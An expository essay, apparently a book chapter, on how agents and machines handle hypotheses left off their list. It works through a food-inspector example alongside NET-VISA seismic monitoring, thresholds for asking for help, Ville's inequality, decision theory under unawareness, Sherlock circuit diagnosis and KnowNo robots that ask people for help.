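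Ge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance what degree a question will need, and that the method can't represent independence between uncertain quantities. The urn example depends on independent draws, so the method doesn't replace sampling there. It is better suited to an agent that has a few general rules and wants a guaranteed limit.

### Detecting earthquakes and nuclear tests

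NET-VISA is a large practical application that Arora's doctoral thesis, *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, classes as an open-universe model. It processes data for the organization that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. About 120 seismic stations around the world send signals to a data centre in Vienna, where software works out which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion. Nobody knows beforehand how many events there were. *NET-VISA* (2013), by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, reports that the existing system missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant magnitude range, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. Analysts corrected its list by hand.

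In the model, an unknown event is any seismic disturbance of magnitude 2 or more, with its own time, place, depth and magnitude. The number of events has a Poisson prior averaging 4.6 per hour. For the location, 99.9% of the prior probability follows the map of past events, and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over the whole Earth, so the model allows for an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes. Each event sends out up to 14 types of wave, and each station detects each type with a probability that depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. So if a station would probably have detected an event but didn't, that is evidence against the event.

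All other detections count as noise. Each station produces false detections at its own average rate, and a strong signal often sets off further detections in its tail, called the coda. Detections from events below magnitude 2 also count as noise, because those events are too small to matter for the treaty.

The program starts by treating every detection as noise. It then uses single detections to propose events, attaches other detections to them, and adjusts their times and places. Each event's score is the probability of the program's explanation with the event included, divided by the probability without it, when its detections are treated as noise again. The program deletes any event that scores below 1. It outputs only the most probable list of events it can find, and Arora, Russell and Sudderth concede that this is not fully Bayesian. To get the probability of an unknown event, an agent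 would need the sampling methods above.

The table shows how many of the events on the analysts' corrected list NET-VISA and the earlier system each found. The data centre ran the second and third tests itself.

| Test | Events on the analysts' list | Found by the earlier system | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week in March 2009 | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Three months from June 2012 | 7,898 | 75.0% | 86.3% |
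| 27.5 hours from the Tohoku earthquake, March 2011 | 1,078 | 69.3% | 80.0% |

In the first test, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the earlier system, without reporting more false ones. In the three-month test the reduction was 45%, or 55% excluding events with too few automatic detections for either system to find. About half of the events NET-VISA reported in those three months matched nothing on the analysts' list, about the same proportion as for the earlier system. NET-VISA had a slight advantage in the comparison, because it could propose events from the network's auxiliary stations and the earlier system could not.

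Regional earthquake services, which have many more stations in their own areas, confirmed that some of the unmatched events were real events the analysts had missed. In the continental United States, the analysts' list contained 3.0% of the 132 events on the regional list, and NET-VISA found 14.4%. NET-VISA also inferred an event near Kazakhstan from detections at three stations. Neither the earlier system nor the analysts had listed it, but a regional service confirmed it. It was an unknown object in the same sense as in the urn example, since no single station's data could establish that it existed.

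Ten years later the data centre was still testing the software. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes trials of a new version on a copy of the centre's working system.

### More objects, but no new kinds

The inspector can build the same sort of model. Suppose she gives the number of bad suppliers a Poisson prior with a mean of 0.01, which makes the chance of at least one about 1%. She also assumes that each bad supplier infects half of all dishes, independently of the kitchen. With one bad supplier, a dish tests positive 60% of the time in a careless kitchen and 50.5% of the time in a clean one, so the probability of five positives in a row, averaged over the two kinds of kitchen, is 5.5%. Without a bad supplier, that probability is 0.016%. After five positives, the probability of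 at least one bad supplier rises from 1% to 78%, although she doesn't know who it is.

But the model doesn't include contaminated strips as a possible cause. If they are the real cause, she will blame a supplier who doesn't exist, and more data will make the error worse. After twenty positives in a row, the model gives a 67% probability that there are at least two bad suppliers.

The same problem came up with NET-VISA. Arora, Russell and Sudderth say that if they had not modelled coda detections separately, the program would have explained many of them by adding earthquakes that never happened. Up to half of all detections are coda detections. The program could not have discovered the coda by itself, however many events its prior allowed, so people who knew some seismology had to add it to the model.

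Leaving a law out of a model can have the same effect as leaving out a kind of object, though it sometimes does little harm. NET-VISA assumes that events happen independently at a constant rate. After the Tohoku earthquake, aftershocks near its source were five times as frequent as earthquakes normally are worldwide. This badly violated the assumption, yet 98.4% of the events that NET-VISA reported in that period matched one on the analysts' list, probably because many of the aftershocks were large enough for a lot of stations to detect, so the data outweighed the prior.

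In *Exploring Unknown Universes in Probabilistic Relational Models*, Braun and Möller (2020) allow the set of individuals to be unknown and put probabilities on how many there might be, such as how many people an epidemic could reach. But they explicitly assume that "the model itself accurately describes relations" between those individuals. This is a weaker form of realizability, since the truth may include any number of objects but only the listed kinds and relations.

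A modeler could add a kind of object called "unknown cause" and put a Poisson prior on the number of those too. The modeler would then have to specify how an unknown cause affects a dish. Barnard asked the same question about "something else."

Open-universe models therefore solve the part of the catch-all problem that concerns unlisted objects of a known kind. The prior on the number of such objects sets the starting share, and the properties of the kind determine the prediction, so the inspector can defend both with what she knows about suppliers. She still needs a separate catch-all for everything else. If she gives that catch-all 1%, lets it average over all infection rates as before, and gives the remaining 99% to the model with suppliers, its share after five positives is 70%, compared with 91% when her list had no suppliers on it. The possibility of a bad supplier makes the five positives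 less surprising, but the catch-all is still the most probable explanation.

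## Deciding when the share is large enough to ask for help

Whether or not her list includes unknown suppliers, the inspector gives "something else" a large share of the probability after five positive dishes. She can act on her list and close the restaurant, or she can first send the strips to a laboratory. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the size of the share.

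### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of being wrong

Suppose that closing the restaurant on the strength of a wrong list costs 100 units, and that a laboratory test costs 5 and always reveals the problem. If she acts at once, she loses 100 with a probability equal to the catch-all's share. If she asks, she loses 5 whatever the truth is. Asking is therefore better when

share × loss from acting on a wrong list > cost of asking

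Dividing both sides by the loss gives a threshold of 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. She listed only the two kitchens and gave a 1% starting share to the catch-all that averages over all infection rates. The catch-all's share was 4.6% after one positive dish and 14% after two, so she asks for help after the second. If the laboratory charged 50, the threshold would be 50%, and she would ask after the fourth positive dish, when the share reaches 72%.

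If the laboratory finds the problem only half the time, asking saves half the loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 10%. The rule also ignores the option of testing another dish before deciding. An exact solution would compare the costs of every way the inspection could continue, but a simple threshold may come close. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, a 2026 overview of methods for comparing two versions of a product, reports that thresholds on the Bayes factor often approximate the best stopping rule for a certain class of costs. The Bayes factor is the number by which the data multiply the odds, here x ÷ A.

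### A limit on false alarms

A low threshold catches trouble early but produces more false alarms. The inspector also checks her share after every dish, so an unlucky run of results at any point can raise it above the threshold. Even so, the chance of a false alarm has an upper limit that does not depend on how many dishes she tests.

The argument uses odds, which are the share divided by one minus the share, so a 1% share means odds of 1/99. Each result multiplies them, as before, by the catch-all's probability for it divided by the list's. Suppose the list is right, so that results turn up with the probabilities the list gives them. For the first dish, the list gives a positive 10.5% and a negative 89.5%, and the catch-all gives each 50%. The average multiplier is

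0.105 × (0.5 ÷ 0.105) + 0.895 × (0.5 ÷ 0.895) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The list's probabilities cancel, as the agent's own did in the calculation of the expected share. The same happens at every later dish, so when the list is right, the odds on the catch-all do not change on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives the general proof.

Now imagine many inspections in which the list is right. In each one the inspector stops at the first alarm or, if there is none, at some final dish agreed in advance. Her odds when she stops still average 1/99, because no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable. If a fraction p of the inspections end in an alarm, the odds in those are at least the threshold odds, and in the others they are at least zero. The average is therefore at least p times the threshold odds, which gives

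p ≤ starting odds ÷ threshold odds

A 50% threshold means odds of 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/99, or about 1%. A 5% threshold means odds of 1/19, so the chance is at most 19/99, or about 19%. The limit holds however many dishes we inspect. This limit, which also applied to the zealot testing widgets, is known as Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who introduced this kind of process into probability theory in his 1939 thesis. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains how Ville interpreted it in terms of betting. A gambler who starts with one unit, bets at fair odds and never borrows has at most one chance in a hundred of ever holding a hundred units.

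| Threshold | Positive dishes in a row needed to pass it | Highest possible chance of a false alarm, for any number of dishes | Actual chance within ten dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 3 | 4.0% | 0.85% |
| 50% | 4 | 1.0% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.11% | 0.02% |

The actual chances are lower partly because the inspection could continue past ten dishes, and partly because the odds jump past the threshold instead of landing on it. This overshoot matters here because a single dish can change the odds nearly fivefold, although *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice and says that people often treat the overshoot as minor.

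The limit applies to the list as a whole, with each listed kitchen turning up as often as its prior implies. For one particular kitchen, the limit has to be divided by that kitchen's prior within the list. If the kitchen is careless, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 38% at the 5% threshold and 2% at the 50% threshold. A listed hypothesis with a prior of one in a hundred has almost no protection, even though an alarm raised when it is true is equally mistaken.

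The limit also holds only if the inspector fixes the catch-all's prediction before she sees each result. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) adds that Ville's inequality lets people stop or continue whenever they like, but does not by itself let them change the later experiment or how they measure the evidence.

The limit also grows with the starting share. If she starts at 1.6%, the estimate from the office's file, the limit for a 5% threshold rises to 31%. If she starts at 33%, by giving equal shares to clean, careless and "something else", the share is over the threshold before she tests anything.

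### When the loss is unknown

The loss of 100 came from closing a sound restaurant. But "something else" also covers a filthy kitchen that infects most of its dishes, and closing that restaurant is right and loses nothing. It could also cover a supplier who is poisoning hospitals, and then the loss from spending a day on the wrong culprit might be far more than 100. If the loss were 10, the threshold would be 50%. If it were 10,000, the threshold would be 0.05%, and the inspector's starting share of 1% would already be above it, so she would go to the laboratory before the first dish.

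Economists and philosophers study this problem as "awareness of unawareness", which means knowing that your list of possibilities may be incomplete. The simplest treatment, in Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, sets out a decision as a table with a row for each option and a column for each possible event, then adds a column headed "??". This "subjective catch-all" stands for the contingencies that the agent thinks she may later be able to describe. She gives the column a probability and each option a value in it.

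Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere. Its side effects on a global scale are mostly unknown. Suppose a government values it at +10 if nothing unforeseen happens, gives unforeseen outcomes a 5% probability and values them at −300. The total is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300, or −5.5, so the government should decline, even though the plan looks good when only foreseen outcomes are counted. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that caution about the unknown is compatible with the standard advice to maximize expected utility, that is, to choose the option with the best average outcome. They also point out that the unknown can be attractive, since people go to film festivals partly to discover genres they have never heard of.

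They suggest that an agent can learn from past surprises when to expect more, particularly in new or complicated situations. This helps the agent estimate the probability of the extra column, but not the −300.

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, treat the missing number as a matter of the agent's attitude toward the unknown. They add "none of the above" to the consequences the agent can describe, and prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if it had its own utility. Fear of the unknown makes that utility low and the agent prudent, while excitement makes it high and the agent bold.

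Their example is a choice between an established medicine and a new one that did better in tests but might have side effects nobody has thought of. Suppose the old medicine works for 60% of patients and fails for the rest, while the new one works for 70%, fails for 20% and does something unforeseen to 10%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the new medicine is better as long as the unforeseen outcome is worth more than −1. Two doctors who agree on every probability can therefore prescribe different medicines if they disagree about how bad the unforeseen outcome would be.

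Karni and Vierø infer the utility of "none of the above" from an agent's choices, and they restrict those choices to promises that somebody could keep. An agent can promise to deliver whatever new consequence turns up, but only in cases where one does turn up. The resulting number describes how the agent feels about the unknown, and the theory doesn't require that feeling to match the danger. If the inspector assigned a loss of 20 to "something else", the threshold would be 25% and the call would come after the third dish. Under the theory, that would be as rational as assigning a loss of 100.

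Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, go further and allow extra caution towards options that the agent does not understand. They describe an oil trader who can think of only two things that affect the price, peace and war in the Middle East, and knows that neither determines the price. She can also bet on a racehorse, and she knows that the result depends only on whether the horse has recovered from an injury. She would rather win $100 if the horse wins than if oil ends above $110 a barrel, and she would also rather win $100 if the horse loses than if oil ends at or below $110.

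No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. The first implies that the horse is more likely to win than oil is to end above $110, and the second implies that the horse is more likely to lose than oil is to end at or below $110. Walker and Dietz think she may still be reasonable, because she understands the race and does not understand the oil market.

In their theory, the agent replaces the uncertain payoff of a poorly understood option with a single figure, worse than the average if she is "ignorance averse", then calculates as usual. Suppose the inspector thinks the loss under "something else" is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The average is 100, but an ignorance-averse inspector might use the square root of the average squared loss, which is 141. Her threshold then falls from 5% to 3.5%, and she asks after the first positive dish.

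The theory also permits the opposite attitude, so it describes caution without requiring it. The agent must still assign a probability to each payoff, even in states the agent cannot fully describe. Walker and Dietz defend this requirement with an example about climate policy. If a government could not hold such beliefs, it would have to regard a 90% cut in emissions and a 30% cut as equally good, even if it assumed that temperature depends sensitively on greenhouse gases.

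The forum post *Unawareness as a computational constraint* argues against special methods of this kind. It treats an unaware agent as one with limited computing power, and argues that ordinary precise probabilities suit the uncertainty that remains. An inspector who accepted this would use the average loss of 100 and keep her 5% threshold. This seems right if her estimate of the average is reasonably accurate, but she may have little reason to trust an average over outcomes she cannot name.

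Under all these theories, someone has to supply a number for the unknown loss, and none of the theories provides a way to check it. A designer can often make the number easier to choose by limiting what the agent can do. If the inspector can only close a restaurant or leave it open, her employer may be able to put a ceiling on the loss she could cause. A ceiling of 500 would give a threshold of 1%. There is no comparable ceiling for an agent with wide powers.

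### Planning for the worst credible case

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that doesn't need a list of possible disasters. It learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be human. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models, hypotheses about how its environment responds to its actions. At each step it does the following.

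1. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fixed fraction β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan whose worst result among those models is best. That worst result is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
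4. It defers to the mentor if that estimate beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help become rare. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, provided that recognizing the event takes no more computation than the agent's world-models are allowed.

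The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can count against this model relative to the truth, so the agent keeps it among its credible models and avoids any plan that would cause the event. The remaining risk is that the data temporarily mislead the agent enough for it to drop the model. Cohen and Hutter limit this risk with the same kind of inequality as for false alarms. The chance of causing the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the model's prior. If that prior is one in a thousand, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of at least 99.999%.

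The guarantee assumes that the truth is among the world-models. Adding a catch-all that allows any outcome, in case the truth is not among them, makes the agent defer whenever the catch-all is one of the credible models. For every action, the catch-all contains a world that fits everything observed so far and gives zero reward from now on, so the pessimistic value of every plan is zero.

For the inspector, with β at 95%, this happens after a single positive dish. The careless kitchen then has a probability of 90.9%, the catch-all 4.59% and the clean kitchen 4.54%, so the catch-all is the second model the agent takes. With β at 99.999%, the catch-all is among the credible models from the start and stays there as long as its share is above one in 100,000. If the kitchen is careless and the catch-all averages over infection rates, its share takes about four million dishes to fall from 1% to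 that level. If the catch-all makes no definite prediction about the dishes either, its share may never fall, and the agent may defer forever.

The specific disasters in Cohen and Hutter's design do not cause this trouble because observations can refute them. A model in which reward stops at the tenth step loses all its probability when that step goes well, but under a catch-all that allows any outcome, the disaster could always come at the next step. Pessimism itself causes some of the difficulty, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda selected credible models in a similar way for their 2021 imitation learner, described earlier, which does not use rewards.

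### Testing the fit directly

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think researchers should do without the catch-all. They doubt that anyone could calculate its likelihood and cite Fitelson and Thomason's argument that including it would substantially change the other probabilities.

Their stronger objection is to the concept itself. In social science, they say, every model in use is false, and with enough data an analyst could reject any of them. If the catch-all means that no listed hypothesis is true, its probability should be 1 before any data arrive and can never rise. The inspector has the same problem, because no real kitchen infects exactly 20% of its dishes. The asking rule therefore makes sense only if "something else" means something different enough from the listed hypotheses to change her decision.

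Gelman and Shalizi recommend using Bayes' rule to estimate a model's parameters, then checking the model's fit. The analyst uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets of the same size as the real one, and compares some feature of the simulations with the real data. After two positive dishes, the inspector's fitted model gives almost all its probability to the careless kitchen, which would produce two positives out of two 4% of the time. If her threshold for suspicion were 5%, she would now doubt the model, without having had to give "something else" a starting share or a prediction.

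They describe doing this in their own research on American voting. Their first model assumed that income affected the vote by the same amount in every state. Graphs comparing the model with survey data showed a poor fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any model was true. The graphs also showed how the model was failing, which the catch-all's share does not show.

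The analyst still has to decide which feature to compare. Suppose the inspector tests twenty dishes and gets sixteen negatives followed by four positives. A careless kitchen produces four or more positives in twenty dishes 59% of the time, so the count looks normal. It produces a run of at least four positives only 2% of the time, so the order looks suspicious. The choice of feature, like the choice of what the catch-all predicts, determines which surprises the inspector can notice.

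Gelman and Shalizi quote a Bayesian reply from a textbook by the statistician Mark Schervish, who says that tests without an alternative hypothesis have no place in Bayesian statistics, and that anyone willing to consider a model outside the list should add it to the list. Gelman and Shalizi call this "deeply unhelpful advice", because nobody could include every distribution that might be correct. They are right about an inspector who has not thought of contaminated strips, since she cannot add that hypothesis to her list.

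A better Bayesian reply is that the test does not give the inspector the probability she needs to decide whether to ask for help. The 4% after two dishes is the chance of such data in a careless kitchen, not the chance that the list is wrong, so she cannot multiply it by a loss of 100 and compare the result with the loss from asking. Also, if she repeated the simple test after every dish and rejected the list whenever the figure fell below 5%, she would eventually reject a true hypothesis, whereas Ville's inequality holds however often she checks.

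An inspector can also combine the two approaches. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* explains that one divided by the largest Bayes factor so far can be used as the result of a significance test, even if the analyst keeps collecting data. If the inspector distrusts her starting share, she can drop it and ask for help when x ÷ A first reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. With the average over infection rates, the ratio is 16.6 after two positive dishes and 62.5 after three, so she calls the laboratory after the third. She still has to choose what "something else" predicts, and the 5% limit no longer takes into account how bad a mistake would be.

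## Fault diagnosis and robots with a "none of these" option

An engineer who builds a catch-all hypothesis into a machine has to choose the numbers that the inspector chose for herself. By 1989, a program that finds faults in electronic circuits had an explicit "unknown" fault. Some robots now have a similar option, or infer from a person's behaviour that none of their hypotheses fits.

### An unknown fault mode

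Early diagnostic programs relied on a list of the ways each component could fail. When a component failed in an unforeseen way, they made useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis. Later programs used only a description of how each component should work, and classed a component as faulty if correct behaviour would contradict the measurements. They could handle unforeseen faults, but they treated far-fetched faults as no less likely than common ones. For example, they rated a light bulb just as likely to stay lit forever, even when disconnected, as to burn out.

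*Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) combines the two approaches. Its program, Sherlock, gives every component a set of modes: working correctly, several known faults, and an unknown mode. The unknown mode has a small prior and predicts nothing, so no measurement can contradict it.

The example is a chain of three inverters, A, B and C. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Each has a 99% chance of working and a 0.1% chance of being in its unknown mode. A and B each have a 0.8% chance of being stuck at 1 and a 0.1% chance of being stuck at 0, while C has a 0.1% chance of being stuck at 1 and a 0.8% chance of being stuck at 0. An input of 0 should produce an output of 1, but the output is 0.

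Sherlock multiplies the prior of each combination of modes by the likelihood of the reading. The likelihood is 1 if the combination predicts the reading and 0 if the combination contradicts it. If it does neither, Sherlock treats every possible value as equally likely, so the likelihood is one half in a digital circuit. This is the simplest of the inspector's rules for x, the one that made all records equally probable. De Kleer and Williams concede that the assumption is sometimes invalid.

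After the first reading, the most probable explanations are that B is stuck at 1 and that C is stuck at 0, at 43% each. An unknown fault in C has a probability of only 2.7%. Two more readings, invented here to continue the example, show how the unknown fault can become the most probable explanation.

| Reading | C stuck at 0 | C in its unknown mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Input 0, and C puts out 0 | 43% | 2.7% |
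| Same input, and B puts out 0, as it should | 94% | 5.9% |
| Input 1, and C puts out 1 | 0% | 100% |

The second reading shows that C received a 0 and failed to turn it into a 1, so C is faulty. The first reading had already ruled out "stuck at 1", and the third rules out "stuck at 0". Without the unknown mode, every combination would now have a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The unknown mode lets the program identify C as the faulty component, and a technician can replace C without knowing what went wrong inside it.

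The unknown mode gained little until the last known fault failed to explain the readings. Whenever a known fault correctly predicts a reading that the unknown mode does not, the unknown mode loses half its weight. In the original example, the next reading agrees with all the leading "stuck" faults, and the probability of an unknown fault in C falls from 2.7% to 1.4%. An unforeseen fault that produces the same readings as a known one would therefore go unnoticed.

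In this example, the catch-all's share is the probability of the unknown mode, which nobody calibrated. Sherlock takes its priors as given, and an engineer could estimate them from repair records, as the inspector estimated her 1.6%. The order of the priors matters more than their exact size, because a contradiction removes a known fault completely.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, Sherlock chooses the next measurement that should leave the least uncertainty. In the example, measuring the output of B scores 0.31 and measuring the output of A scores 0.72, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is useless. B's output is better because it separates the two leading explanations.

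The inspector could use the same method by treating the kitchen and the strips as two components and giving each a 1% prior for an unknown mode. Under Sherlock's rule, five positives have a probability of 1/32 if either component is in that mode. After the five positives, an unknown fault in the strips has a probability of 40%, an unknown fault in the kitchen alone has about the same, and the listed kitchens with sound strips have the remaining 20%. She could then distinguish the two unknown faults by dipping a fresh strip in sterile water. A positive would show that the strips are at fault, and a negative would lower the probability of that to 25%. Testing another dish would not distinguish them, because a positive has an even chance under both. With her single catch-all, she had a 91% probability of an unknown fault but no indication of which component to check.

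Giving every component an unknown mode greatly increases the number of combinations. Sherlock normally works with about five leading diagnoses and ignores any that is less than a hundredth as probable as the best. Fitelson and Thomason warned against leaving out improbable theories, but Sherlock searches again and brings back the diagnoses it left out when a measurement eliminates the leaders. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock on circuits with up to 400 gates and four modes per gate.

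They also report that Peter Struss, another researcher in the field, argued against both probabilities and the unknown mode, and preferred to introduce fault modes only when necessary. His approach avoids inventing a prior for "unknown", but it loses a way to rank an unforeseen fault against a rare known one.

The unknown mode covers unforeseen behaviour of components in the circuit diagram. If a stray drop of solder connects two wires, the diagram is wrong. Sherlock can still explain the readings by putting one or more working components in their unknown modes, but replacing those components will not fix the fault.

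NASA flight-tested a related diagnosis program, Livingstone, on the Deep Space One spacecraft in 1999. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, that version tracked only one hypothesis at a time. Its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several and can revise earlier diagnoses when new observations arrive. Tracking several matters for a catch-all, which is rarely the most probable explanation at first. After the second reading in the table, a program that tracked only one hypothesis would keep "C stuck at 0" and discard the 5.9%. *Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes* (Hofbaur and Williams, 2002) covers the unknown mode for hybrid systems, which combine switching between modes with continuous change.

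### The leak probability

A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, often handles unlisted causes with a "leak", the probability that an effect occurs when none of its listed causes is present. In De Raedt and Kimmig's house alarm example, the chance of no burglary is 0.9 and the chance of no earthquake is 0.8. If the alarm has a leak of 1%, it sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 28.7%. When it sounds, the probability that neither listed cause is present is 0.72 × 0.01 ÷ 0.287, or 2.5%. If the owner then rules out both causes, that probability becomes 100%, as it did for the unknown mode in the circuit.

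An ordinary leak, however, acts independently in each case, while an unknown fault persists across cases. If the inspector gives every dish a 1% leak, the chance of a positive rises from 20% to 20.8% in a careless kitchen and from 1% to 2% in a clean one. After five positives, she is still 99.999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Contaminated strips affect all five dishes at once, but a leak models the positives as five separate accidents. A leak therefore suits occasional oddities better than a missing hypothesis about the whole visit.

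### A language model that can choose "an option not listed here"

Circuits have a fixed set of parts, but a household robot may receive almost any instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a large language model, a program trained to predict text, to propose what a robot should do next.

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different possible actions.
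2. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The language model then has to answer with the letter of the correct option, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter.
4. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The person can pick an action from the remaining options or, if "an option not listed here" is correct, supply the missing action. A set containing only that option would count as certainty under step 4, but it gives the robot no action to take, so the robot would still need to ask.

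The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning unreliable scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose the robot's owner wants the right action to be in the set at least 85% of the time. Engineers collect 400 scenarios, identify the correct option in each, and record the probability that the language model gave it. They use the 341st highest of these probabilities as the threshold. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, the probability of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when ranked with the others. The chance that it reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%.

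This argument does not require the language model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the threshold falls, the sets become larger, and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter version, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration samples they might have drawn. Labelling 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for tasks with a single decision.

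Suppose the threshold is 12% and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. If the language model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 30%, the robot asks which bowl. If it gives the plastic bowl 84% and the fifth letter, "an option not listed here", 13%, the robot also asks, because the catch-all is above the threshold. The earlier rule compared how bad it is to ask with how bad it is to make a mistake, whereas KnowNo's owner chooses a success rate and accepts as many requests as that rate requires.

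Ren and colleagues tested three robot set-ups on real hardware. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. In the second, a mobile robot ran errands in an office kitchen, such as throwing away whichever item was rotten. In the third, the robot had two arms and every instruction was ambiguous. The right-plan figures for the second and third tests come from larger sets of trials, not all of which the robots physically carried out.

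| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help | Right plan with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 50 trials | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 41% |
| Kitchen errands | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 62% |
| Two arms | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 trials | 92% of trials | – |

The robots came close to their targets in all three tests, but they often asked for help. A simpler method, which adds options from the most probable down until their total probability passes a set level, needed more help to reach the same share of correct plans. It asked in 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen trials. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, and the arms sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, so the kitchen robot completed just 76% of its tasks.

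In simulation, how often the robot asked for help depended on the kind of ambiguity. With a target of 85%, it asked in 18% of trials when the instruction used an odd word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 79% when the instruction used a vague number, such as "a few blocks".

These results are little evidence of how well the catch-all works. Most of the ambiguities could be settled by choosing among actions the language model could list, and the success and help rates combine those cases with any in which the right action was missing. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. If the right action is missing from the list in one scenario in ten, and the robot always fails in those scenarios but succeeds in 95% of the others, its overall success rate is 85.5%, which still meets its target. To check the catch-all, engineers would have to calibrate or test separately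 on scenarios where the right action is missing.

The probability a model gives the fifth letter, E, can also reflect a preference for the letter itself, not only a judgment that the right action is missing. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the new model favoured D and E regardless of what they stood for. Conformal prediction compensated, and the robot still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios instead of 67%. Shuffling the options spreads this bias evenly over many scenarios but doesn't remove it from any one of them.

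The guarantee also depends on the new scenarios resembling the 400 old ones, just as the inspector's count of past causes is useful only if new cases resemble old ones. A robot moved from an office kitchen to a hospital would have no guarantee until someone recalibrated it. The person must also answer truthfully, and the text given to the language model must mention every relevant object. If the robot fails to see the metal bowl, the text won't mention it, and the robot will have no reason to ask which bowl to use.

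### When a person's corrections make no sense

A robot can also lack a hypothesis about what people want. Suppose it carries a cup of coffee to a table, and its designers have programmed it to consider three things a person might care about: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Each of the robot's hypotheses is a set of weights on these three features. Someone worried about coffee on their clothes pushes the arm away from their body, but none of the robot's hypotheses involves the person's body.

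Robots that learn from people usually model a person as acting roughly in line with some goal. In the standard formula, the probability of a movement is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost measures how badly the movement serves the goal and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and at very large β the person almost always picks the best movement. Designers normally fix β in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers β together with the goal.

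If a person chooses between two movements with costs of 1 and 3, someone with β = 2 would pick the higher-cost one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, and someone with β = 0 would pick it half the time. Seeing a person pick it multiplies the odds of β = 0 against β = 2 by about 28. When a movement has a high cost under every goal on the list, low values of β become the most probable for each one.

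At β = 0, every movement is equally likely whatever the goal, so this value serves as a catch-all. The movement is then no evidence for one goal over another, and the robot's beliefs about goals don't change. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low, the robot could stop and ask for clarification, ignore the correction, or give it less weight.

The first test used demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a cupboard shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from a laptop, a goal on the robot's list. In ten of the twelve cases, the robot identified the right goal with a high β. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal missing from the list, β was low for every goal.

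Two further tests exposed weaknesses. In one, people again protected their clothes but started from a different position, and some of their movements happened to avoid the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a goal on the robot's list. The robot's formula favoured dropping the arm to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single good demonstration looked irrational. The robot did identify the right goal from all twelve demonstrations together. The robot can therefore fail to detect that a goal is missing from its list when a listed goal explains the same movements, and can have low confidence in a list that contains the right goal when people move in ways its formula does not predict.

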